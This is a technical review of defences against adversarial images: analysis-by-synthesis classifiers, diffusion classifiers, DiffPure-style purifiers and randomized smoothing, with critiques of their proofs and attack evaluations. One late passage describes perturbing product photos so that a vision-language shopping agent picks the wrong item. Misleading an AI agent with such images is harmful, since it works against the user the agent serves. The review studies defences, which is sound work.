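Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier of this kind and called it analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained ten variational autoencoders, one on the images of each digit, with latent codes of eight numbers. The encoders are neural networks that an attacker could fool, so ABS uses them only in training. To classify an image x, it does the following for each class c:

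1. Try 8,000 random latent codes and keep the best.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Record the cost of the result.

The class with the lowest cost wins. Apart from constants that do not affect the ranking, the cost is

A_c(x) = min over z of ‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² + σ²‖z‖₂²,

where σ is the amount of pixel noise that the model assumes. The second term penalises unusual codes, because typical codes lie near zero.

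To bound the effect of a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε, let y be the predicted class and z_y its best code for x. Let r be the distance from x to G_y(z_y), and d the distance from x to the range of another class c. After the attack, the code z_y is still available to class y, so the cost of y is at most (r + ε)² + σ²‖z_y‖₂². The range of c has come closer by at most ε, so the cost of c is at least (d − ε)². Class y therefore still beats class c if

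ε < (d² − r² − σ²‖z_y‖₂²) / (2(d + r)).

The bound for the image is the smallest of these limits over all other classes. With r = 4, d = 6 and a code penalty of 2, the limit is 0.9. Without the penalty, it is (d − r)/2 = 1, as in the simpler argument.

The formula printed in the paper instead leaves d unsquared and reverses the sign of a constant, so it does not follow from the two inequalities before it. This may be only a typing error, but it leaves some doubt about which version produced the reported figures.

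On the MNIST test set, Schott and colleagues report an average bound of 0.690, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method that guaranteed robustness for an ordinary network. The average bound does not cover even one pixel flipped from black to white. The best attack on each image needed a median size of 2.3, more than three times the average bound. (One figure is a mean and the other a median, so the comparison is rough.)

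Part of the gap comes from the proof, which lets the perturbation move directly away from one reconstruction and directly towards another class at the same time. A single perturbation usually cannot do both. The attacks may also have missed smaller perturbations. One attack, designed for ABS, repeatedly moved the image 1% of the way towards the reconstruction from the most likely wrong class. Others followed gradients estimated from the model's outputs, because the search makes exact gradients hard to obtain. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty may give ABS an unfair advantage.

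The table gives accuracy against all the attacks combined for each measure of perturbation size. The adversarially trained network was trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and the last column shows results for a version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Attack limit on MNIST | Undefended network | Adversarial training | ABS | ABS with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 size 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
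| ℓ∞ size 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS did well against ℓ2 attacks and attacks that change a few pixels. The adversarial images that fooled it often looked to people like a blend of two digits. Nearly all the robustness to ℓ∞ attacks came from the rounding. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS reached only 54% accuracy on clean images.

### Where an inexact search enters the bound

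The proof requires the true distance d from the image to the range of every other class. A search that stops before finding the nearest point in a range overestimates d. If the true distance in the example were 5 instead of 6, the limit would fall from 0.9 to 0.39.

Schott and colleagues state this assumption and argue that their estimates are very tight because the latent space is smooth and has only eight dimensions. That is plausible, but a grid of 8,000 points in eight dimensions has only about three points along each dimension. Their margin of error, ±0.005 over ten runs with different random seeds, measures how closely the searches agree, but all of them could have missed the same code.

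The deployed system also has to search again on the attacked image. If the loss it finds for class y exceeds the true minimum by s, the numerator of the bound shrinks by s. Poor searches for the other classes do no harm at this stage, because they only raise the losses found for those classes. The 0.690 bound therefore applies to an ideal version of ABS, and certifying the deployed version would require proofs about both searches.

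### Certifying a likelihood instead of a label

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, avoid the search by keeping the encoder. A variational autoencoder scores each image with a lower bound on its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the image. Condessa and Kolter compute a provable limit on how far any perturbation up to a given ℓ∞ size can reduce this score.

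Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with a range of possible values and carries the ranges through the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, its output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. Repeating this through the encoder, the latent code and the decoder gives a worst-case score, which training maximises in place of the usual one.

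For MNIST models trained with ℓ∞ size 0.1, the worst-case score on test images was −54.5, and the score without an attack was −43.4. An ordinary autoencoder scored higher without an attack, at −28.4, and generated sharper digits. In one example with a PGD attack of the same size, the ordinary model's score fell from −28.3 to −114.0, while the robust model's fell from −41.3 to −50.1. On CIFAR-10, robust training lowered the score without an attack by more, from −76.1 to −138.6, and the guaranteed score was −296.5.

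Condessa and Kolter's certificate guarantees a minimum likelihood score for an image under attack, but it doesn't guarantee the predicted label. It could help a defence that rejects unlikely images, since an attacker could not get a clean image rejected if its guaranteed score were above the threshold. However, an attacker who wants a wrong label can also raise the score of the wrong class, and Condessa and Kolter leave attacks that raise a likelihood to future work. Certifying the label would require one model per class and a proof that the lowest possible score for the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class. Interval methods can in principle give both limits, although the ranges tend to widen with each layer.

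### Turning a diffusion model into a classifier

Diffusion models describe photographs far better than small autoencoders do, and many accept a class label, such as "horse", that specifies what to generate. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model as a classifier. The method adds random noise ε to the image x at level t to get x_t, has the network predict the noise once for each class label y, and picks the class with the smallest average squared error. If the image shows a horse, the label "horse" should help the network separate the picture from the noise.

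The justification comes from Bayes' theorem. The training of a diffusion model maximises a lower bound on log p(x|y), the log-likelihood of the image given the class, and this bound is a constant minus the weighted prediction error

e_y(x) = E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖₂² ],

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, w_t is a weight for each noise level, and E averages over noise levels and random draws. If all classes are equally common and the bound is exact, the probability of class y is exp(−e_y(x)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.

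In practice, the classifier can be more accurate when its weights depart from those derived using Bayes' theorem. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, tested different weights on clean CIFAR-10 images. The derived weights gave 44.5% accuracy, and those used to train the network gave 94.9%.

The 2023 paper also derives the classifier that a perfect diffusion model would produce. This classifier compares the input with stored examples of each class, giving more weight to the closest ones, and it kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ size 8/255. However, the perfect model minimises its error on the test images as well as the training images, so in effect it has memorised the clean version of every attacked image. The attacked image also stays close to that clean version, because a perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74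 on CIFAR-10, which is small compared with the typical distance between two photographs. The 100% accuracy is therefore little evidence of how the classifier would perform on new images.

The trained diffusion classifier kept 35.9% accuracy. To improve on this, Chen and colleagues adjust the input before classifying it. They take five gradient steps, moving each pixel by at most 8/255, to reduce the diffusion model's prediction error when it is given no class label. They call this step likelihood maximisation and the combined method the Robust Diffusion Classifier. The results below are for 512 CIFAR-10 images, so each could be off by about four percentage points.

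| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ size 8/255 | ℓ2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Two other generative classifiers fell to 0% under both attacks, so scoring by likelihood does not make a classifier robust on its own.

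The 75.7% should be treated with more caution than the 35.9%. Attackers can differentiate directly through the diffusion classifier, but doing so through its five adjustment steps requires second derivatives and a great deal of memory. Chen and colleagues therefore attacked the full system with BPDA, the approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used on Defense-GAN. They could compute exact gradients only for a one-step version, where accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 69.9% under BPDA. This close agreement supports the BPDA result for one step but does not establish it for five. The same adjustment in front of an ordinary classifier gave 71.7%, so most of the reported robustness may come from the adjustment rather than the generative classifier.

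Later work showed that BPDA can greatly overstate the robustness of related defences. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes full gradients through long cleaning procedures. A defence built on an energy-based model, another kind of generative model, had 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA but only 6.1% under this full-gradient attack.

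Randomness may also inflate the figures. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that random noise in diffusion purification misdirects attackers' gradients, even when the attackers average over many draws. Likelihood maximisation also draws a random noise level at each step. Chen and colleagues found that their gradients varied far less between runs than those of diffusion purification, but consistent gradients can still point in a poor direction, especially when BPDA skips part of the calculation.

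### Deriving a certified radius

The 2024 paper examines how quickly the scores of the plain diffusion classifier can change. It uses an equivalent form of the score, in which a network h estimates the clean image from a noisy one and the error is ‖h(x_t, y) − x‖₂². Expanding the square gives ‖h‖₂² − 2h·x + ‖x‖₂², where the last term is the same for every class and cancels. The other terms involve averages of bounded outputs over Gaussian noise.

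Such an average cannot change abruptly, however erratic the network is. Moving x slightly only shifts the cloud of noisy images around it, and the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. The more noise there is, the greater the overlap. From this, Chen and colleagues obtain a limit on how fast each class probability can change, and hence the certified radius

R = √2 · (p_A − p_B) / [ (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · S ].

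Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the predicted class, p_B is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, D is the number of values in the image, and S is the average of w_t/σ_t over the noise levels, where σ_t is the amount of noise at level t. Giving more weight to noisier images reduces S and increases the radius, but also makes the images harder to classify.

Even with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.39 for the model. The average radius was initially 0.0002, and ignoring all noise levels with σ_t of 0.5 or less raised it to 0.156. Even that is smaller than the ℓ2 �size of shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one 8-bit step, which is 0.22. The proof is loose because it assumes that the probabilities change at the fastest possible rate along the whole perturbation.

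### Larger radii from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives larger radii, but it needs a classifier that works on noisy images. Chen and colleagues adapted theirs as follows:

1. Estimate the clean image from the noisy input, without using a class label.
2. Add more noise to the input, at many different levels.
3. For each class, estimate the clean image from these noisier versions with the class label.
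4. Choose the class whose estimates lie closest to the one from step 1.

Smoothing then certifies each image from 10,000 noisy copies, with a 0.1% chance of error. The table gives the share of 512 CIFAR-10 images that were both correctly labelled and certified.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a network trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
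| Diffusion denoiser with an ordinary classifier | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The new method's lead is clear at small radii but slight at large ones. Other smoothing methods reached 52.4% at a radius of 0.75 and 38.0% at 1.0. The new method was at a disadvantage because it used a tenth as many noisy copies as the other methods, and more copies allow a larger certified radius for the same accuracy.

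Step 4 uses an approximate likelihood, but this does not weaken the certificate. Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so a poor approximation reduces accuracy but does not invalidate the proof. In ABS, by contrast, an error in the latent search can make the bound false.

These certificates do not confirm the Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.7%, because they cover a different system and smaller perturbations. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows every value to change by up to 4.6/255, well below the 8/255 that the Robust Diffusion Classifier faced. Chen and colleagues still recommend the plain diffusion classifier over the noised version in practice because they consider it intuitively more robust, but its certificates are too small to support that judgement.

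### Cost per image

A diffusion classifier runs its network once for every combination of class and noise level. With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, labelling one image takes 10,000 runs. Chen and colleagues modified the network to predict for all classes at once, which cuts this to 1,000. Using fewer noise levels barely affected clean accuracy but substantially lowered robust accuracy.

Certification multiplies the computation by the number of noisy copies. For CIFAR-10, 10,000 copies, 1,000 levels and ten classes require 100 million runs per image, although the 2024 paper gives a figure ten times higher. For ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, Chen and colleagues estimate about three million seconds per image on one graphics card, or 35 days. Discarding unlikely classes early reduces this to about 28 hours. With that shortcut and 1,000 noisy copies, they certified 46.3%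 of images at radius 0.25 and 32.8% at radius 1.0. They acknowledge that the amount of computation makes the benefits mainly theoretical.

The basic procedure had not become much simpler by the end of 2025. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) still draws several noise samples and runs the network on them separately for each class. Other researchers use diffusion models without this search over classes. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) classifies images from a diffusion network's internal features at a chosen noise level, and reports good robustness without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses both generated images and diffusion features to improve adversarial training, and adds no computation at classification time. Neither approach gives a certificate through the class scores.

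## Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

A diffusion model can also clean the image and leave the labelling to an ordinary classifier. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Robust Diffusion Classifier, which scores every class, needs thousands of times as much computation per image as purification.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. Later attacks at the same limit reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 46%, and its theorems give no lower bound on that accuracy.

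### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure handles an incoming image x′ as follows:

1. Choose a time t* between 0, where an image has no added noise, and 1, where it is pure noise.
2. Compute the noisy image √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ξ, where ξ is a fresh Gaussian vector and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0 in many small steps. At each step the network estimates which direction leads towards more probable images, and the algorithm moves that way and adds a little new noise.
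4. Pass the result to the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1, this reduces the image's contrast to 95% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attack of 8/255 moves each value by about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is roughly five times as large as the attack at each pixel.

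Projection returns the nearest image in a thin, fixed range. DiffPure has no such range and does not search for a nearest image, so it has no counterpart to the 2η + 2ε bound for projection. Its output also changes from run to run, so a perturbation may fool the classifier on one run and fail on the next.

A larger t* removes more of the attack but also more of the image's content. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied t* from 30 to 300 of the model's 1,000 noise steps. Clean accuracy fell as t* increased. Robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps, then fell because purification had begun to remove too much of the image's content.

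Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with GAN inversion on a larger version of the celebrity photographs, using a classifier that detected eyeglasses. At an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, accuracy was 10.8% with optimisation-based inversion, 75.0% with encoder-based inversion and 90.6% with DiffPure. DiffPure's lead over the encoder may not be real, because the attack used, BPDA, later proved weak against diffusion purifiers.

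### What the theorems cover

Nie and colleagues prove two results to guide the choice of t*. The first is that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, both noised up to time t, falls as t increases for as long as the two distributions differ. Nie and colleagues infer that the noise removes the effect of the perturbations.

But the theorem compares sets of images as a whole, without accounting for which label belongs to which image. Suppose a test set holds one 3 and one 8, and an attacker submits each in place of the other. The distribution has not changed, so the divergence is zero at every t, yet both predicted labels are wrong. The swap would exceed any sensible limit on perturbation size, but the theorem includes no such limit. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the theorem does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its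 original class.

The theorem also doesn't give the divergence at the t* in use. For a single image, the noise at that t* is too weak to erase the perturbation. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of about 3.3 after the shrinking in step 2, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.32, about a tenth as much. Anyone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could tell from the noisy image whether the perturbation was there, and would be wrong less than once in a million times. The noise does make the perturbation hard to see, but the defence depends on what the denoising network does next.

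The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. If δ is the perturbation, then with probability at least 1 − p,

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C + γS.

Here γ grows with t*, S is twice the greatest length of the network's direction estimate, and C² = 2n + 4√(n log(1/p)) + 4 log(1/p) for an image of n values. With t* = 0.1 and p = 1%, the bound's middle term alone is about 14 for CIFAR-10 on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, enough to shift every value by a quarter of its full range. The attack has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74.

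The bound is smallest at t* = 0, when the defence does nothing and the image keeps its whole perturbation. It therefore gives a reason to limit the noise, but it cannot show that purification helps. Even a much tighter bound would not account for the classifier, whose label could still change within the permitted distance.

The same objection applies to LoRID, a 2024 purifier whose error bound also leaves out the deployed classifier. LoRID replaces one long round of noising and denoising with several short ones, and adds a low-rank approximation that discards fine detail. Its theoretical analysis of the error introduced by purification gives a good reason to prefer short rounds.

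### The 70.64% under better attacks

An attacker who wants the exact gradient through DiffPure has to differentiate through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics card usually has. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing and recovers the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver's errors are very small.

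Lee and Kim built a surrogate purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They differentiated through it directly and tested the resulting images on the full purifier. Under the same attack, PGD with gradients averaged over random draws, accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

The type of attack also mattered in Lee and Kim's tests, where AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, 17 points more than PGD did. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the weakness of general-purpose attacks on these defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that this version is sometimes less effective against DiffPure than the standard one.

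Li and colleagues then computed exact gradients by checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 draws. The table compares these evaluations. The classifiers are WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Attack limit | Classifier | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Noise draws per step | Robust accuracy |
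|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28-10 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 70.64% |
| Nie and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70-16 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28-10 | PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70-16 | PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 51.13% |
| Chen and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | – | – | – | – | 53.52% |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70-16 | PGD | Exact | 20 | 45.83% |
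| Nie and colleagues | ℓ2 0.5 | 28-10 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 78.58% |
| Lee and Kim | ℓ2 0.5 | 28-10 | PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 79.45% |

The figure from Chen and colleagues, who built the Robust Diffusion Classifier, appears in the comparison by Li and colleagues without its settings.

The 46.84% and 45.83% that later papers often compare come from different classifiers, so the small gap between them doesn't show that exact gradients barely mattered. On the larger classifier, accuracy fell from 71% to 51% and then to 46%. A typical test uses only 512 images, so the last drop is less certain than the first.

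DiffPure no longer outperformed adversarial training in Lee and Kim's comparison. With the smaller classifier, the best adversarially trained network kept 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.01% under PGD. Nie and colleagues had also reported that purification and adversarial training work better together, but Lee and Kim found that adding purification lowered accuracy. An adversarially trained classifier kept 69.03% by itself, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps, and 52.97% behind one with 200.

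Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5 stayed near 79% under the stronger evaluation. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations more than three times as large in ℓ2 norm, so purification may well be good at removing very small perturbations.

GDMP, a variant that steers the purified image towards the received one to preserve its content, did much worse than DiffPure. Its robust accuracy had been 75.59% under BPDA, but Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06%. Without the steering, the same purifier's robust accuracy was 38.44%. With a different measure of similarity, clean accuracy rose to 93.75% and robust accuracy fell to 6.88%. The received image contains the adversarial perturbation, so steering towards it tends to restore the perturbation.

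*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also used exact gradients through the whole pipeline and found DiffPure and GDMP weaker than first reported. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses a less strict test, which averages over five draws and uses five denoising steps in its standard PGD attack. Robust accuracy from such a test is not comparable with the 45.83%.

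### How much of the protection is randomness

Nie and colleagues also tried a version of DiffPure whose reverse process adds no fresh noise. Its robust accuracy was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version, and they concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger. Using exact gradients, Li and colleagues measured 45.83% for a random reverse process and 41.21% for a deterministic one, a gap of only about five points. The two studies used slightly different samplers and classifiers, but their results suggest that most of the original gap arose because the earlier attack handled randomness poorly.

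Yuezhang and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at ℓ∞ size 8/255, which moved them an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the clean originals. Purification with DiffPure increased that distance to 3.64 and made the images less similar to the originals by a measure meant to reflect human perception. DiffPure therefore does not work by moving an attacked image back towards the clean one.

Yuezhang and Wei then fixed the random numbers so that every image went through the same noise. Purification now shrank a cloud of slightly perturbed copies of one image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. When the numbers varied, copies of a single clean image spread out to a radius of 3.28. The randomness therefore hides a real effect, which they call compression. It mostly shrinks perturbations that lead away from natural images and largely preserves those that lead from one natural image to another. Projection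 onto the circle in the earlier example had the same weakness.

When the attacker knew the random numbers, the amount of compression predicted how robust a purifier was. The rest of the apparent robustness came from misdirected gradients that averaging does not correct. This casts doubt on a reassuring check by Li and colleagues, who doubled their noise draws to 40 and found 45.64% robust accuracy, then doubled their attack steps to 400 and found 46.16%. Their results show that adding draws or steps to the same attack does not help, but a better way of handling randomness still might.

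Yuezhang and Wei cite a test by Liu and colleagues in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% when the randomness was controlled. This test assumes a stronger attacker than the usual white-box one, since a defender can keep fresh random numbers secret, so the figure is not a fair measure of the deployed DiffPure's robust accuracy. It indicates how little protection remains when the attacker knows the noise, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

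Secret randomness also helps less when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an adversarial image fools the system on 20% of runs, ten submissions give an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the runs are independent. Voting over several purified copies makes the answer steadier, but Lee and Kim found that it improved clean accuracy by up to eight points while leaving robust accuracy about the same.

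### One purifier for several kinds of attack

Purification still has strong practical advantages. It works in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. Adversarially trained networks often specialise in one kind of attack, but an ordinary diffusion model does not, because it learns only from clean images. In tests by Nie and colleagues, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks but only 4.8% under StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently. DiffPure kept 70.0% and 55.0% respectively.

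Those DiffPure figures come from the original, weaker evaluation, but the advantage remains under the stronger attack of Li and colleagues, who tested three measures of perturbation size on CIFAR-10. They attacked the purifiers using PGD with exact gradients and 20 draws, and the adversarially trained network using AutoAttack. Their tests ran DiffPure with a faster, five-step reverse process.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 1 |
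|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks, best result | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

A defender who expects only ℓ∞ attacks should prefer adversarial training. One who cannot predict the attack has good reason to prefer a purifier.

ADBM is the purifier that Li and colleagues propose. DiffPure hopes that enough noise will make attacked images look like noisy clean ones. ADBM instead fine-tunes the diffusion model to start from a noisy attacked image and end at the clean one. During training, the input at noise level t is

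√ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ξ + c_t · δ,

where ᾱ_t plays the role of α above. The weight c_t gives δ its full strength at the highest noise level and falls to zero at the end. The network learns to predict the noise together with the right share of the perturbation. To make δ, the training procedure runs three steps of PGD against a fixed classifier. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original model.

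ADBM is less independent of the attack than DiffPure, since it learns from ℓ∞ perturbations aimed at a particular classifier. Even so, it also improved on DiffPure against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and Li and colleagues found that it worked with classifiers not used in its training.

If ADBM's training loss on an image is at most d, a single-step version provably returns an image whose expected squared distance from the clean one is at most T(1 − ᾱ_T)/ᾱ_T · d, where T is the number of noise steps. Unlike DiffPure's bound, this one could in principle reach zero. With T = 100, however, the factor multiplying d is about 11.6. An average squared error of 0.01 per value would allow a typical distance of 9.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is too large for the bound to guarantee much.

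The loss must be small for the perturbation the attacker uses, but a defender who has never seen that perturbation cannot check whether the loss is small. A second theorem states that ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to return a clean image, but the result holds only for infinitely many steps. Neither theorem involves the classifier's decision boundary.

Purifiers also did well against attackers who could only query the system. Li and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, using Square, a random search that needs no gradients, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network kept 67.2% accuracy, DiffPure 92.2% and ADBM 93.3%. The purifiers' random outputs make this kind of search harder, which may again explain part of their lead.

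### A record on ImageNet

Most purifiers add little noise, to preserve the image. NADD, from January 2026, instead adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 16, far larger than any pixel value, and guides the reverse process towards the received image.

Guiding the reverse process towards the received image is risky, as GDMP showed, so NADD guides it towards a random target a short distance away. Each reverse step combines the diffusion model's own direction with a pull towards the target. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops below a certain noise level. When Nguyen and colleagues let the pull continue to the end, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation.

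NADD kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ size 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record. They compare it with 42.15% for an earlier method by Lee and Kim, which purifies each image eight times with gradually increasing noise. But the 42.15% was measured under PGD with averaged gradients, which is usually a much stronger attack on purifiers. On CIFAR-10, for example, NADD kept 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD. Lee and Kim's method kept 55.82% there, also under PGD, so the fairer comparison puts NADD ahead by nearly four points.

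NADD's speed gain is easier to accept. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on a current graphics card, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's method.

These tests used a white-box attack that computed full gradients through the purifier and averaged them over 20 draws. The attack did not exploit how NADD chooses its targets or stops pulling towards them, and Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to these features to future work. Until someone tries one, the 44.23% deserves the same caution as DiffPure's original 70.64%.

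Their theorem concerns the distance between the received image and the partly cleaned image when the pull stops. If the received image contains an attack, staying close to it gives no protection. The proof also wrongly applies a limit for one Gaussian number to the length of an entire noise vector. For a CIFAR-10 image, that length is typically about 55 times the standard deviation of a single value. The proof omits this factor, so the pull it prescribes is too weak to support the stated distance.

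### Attackers who cannot see the purifier

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether an operator can stay safe by keeping the purifier private. The attacker had full access to a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and to the ResNet-50 classifier behind it. They ran 40 steps of PGD, averaging over five draws, and submitted the images to eight other purifiers without querying them or using their gradients.

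At ℓ∞ size 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had labelled correctly beforehand. Three of the eight targets were simple defences (two blurring filters and JPEG compression), and the other five were diffusion purifiers. Even if the attack always beat the simple defences, its average success against the diffusion purifiers was at least about 69%. All the systems shared one classifier, which the attacker knew, so the test does not cover an operator who keeps both the classifier and the purifier private.

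This result also suggests that one of ADBM's black-box tests used a weaker attack than it could have. The test transferred adversarial images made against a classifier with no purifier in front of it, and perturbations made through one purifier are much more likely to survive another.

To explain why attacks transfer between purifiers, Wang and colleagues examined how purifiers respond to small changes. They added random noise of 16/255 to an image five times, averaged ten purified outputs for each noisy copy, and recorded which output pixels still changed. Purifiers with different designs were sensitive in similar regions, so a perturbation that works against one may also work against another. The test used only random noise, not adversarial perturbations.

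*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) studied purification for AI agents that read web pages. The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent would pick it. The perturbation limit was ℓ∞ 64/255, large enough for people to see the changes, though they could still recognise the products.

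The purifier's handling of resolution made a large difference even on unattacked images. Shrinking photographs to the 256 × 256 pixels that the diffusion model requires destroyed small text, which lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at the original resolution lowered it by 4.0 points.

The main purifier in the study, DC-4, uses an attention map to add more noise to the parts of the page the agent attends to, and runs the diffusion network four times. Against an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the purifier, it kept 85.0% accuracy. JPEG compression, coarser colours and added noise kept at most 40.0% at settings that reduced clean accuracy no more than DC-4 did. DC-4 did about as well without the attention map. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each image needs. Against a wider set of attacks,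 it kept 56.7%, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI did worse because it treated the perturbation as ordinary content.

Lin and colleagues then let the attacker optimise through the purifier. DC-4's accuracy fell from 87.5% on the wider set to 57.5%, and JPEG compression's fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. A version of DC-4 that adds more noise outside the attention map fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. The test used only 60 pages, so the 57.5% could be off by about 12 points. Lin and colleagues describe the purifiers' figures as upper bounds on robust accuracy. Their attack averaged over two noise draws per step, while the tests that brought DiffPure down to 46% used twenty.

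## Certificates from denoising many noisy copies

DiffPure's randomness makes any single label hard to guarantee, but randomized smoothing can certify a majority vote over many runs. Each run can use a diffusion model followed by an ordinary classifier.

### The smoothing theorem

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f most often gives to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, considered a label that f gives to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. They proved that g gives this label to every image less than

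R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

away from x in ℓ2 distance. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 means that a standard Gaussian number falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that a share p of the old cloud has the label, and needs to know how small the share of the new cloud could be. It is smallest when a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the label from the rest, with the attack heading straight for the boundary. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so the label keeps a share of at least

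Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The argument depends on f only through p, and f may be random. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the radius R cannot be increased without more information about f, because a classifier with a flat boundary and the same p would change its label just beyond R.

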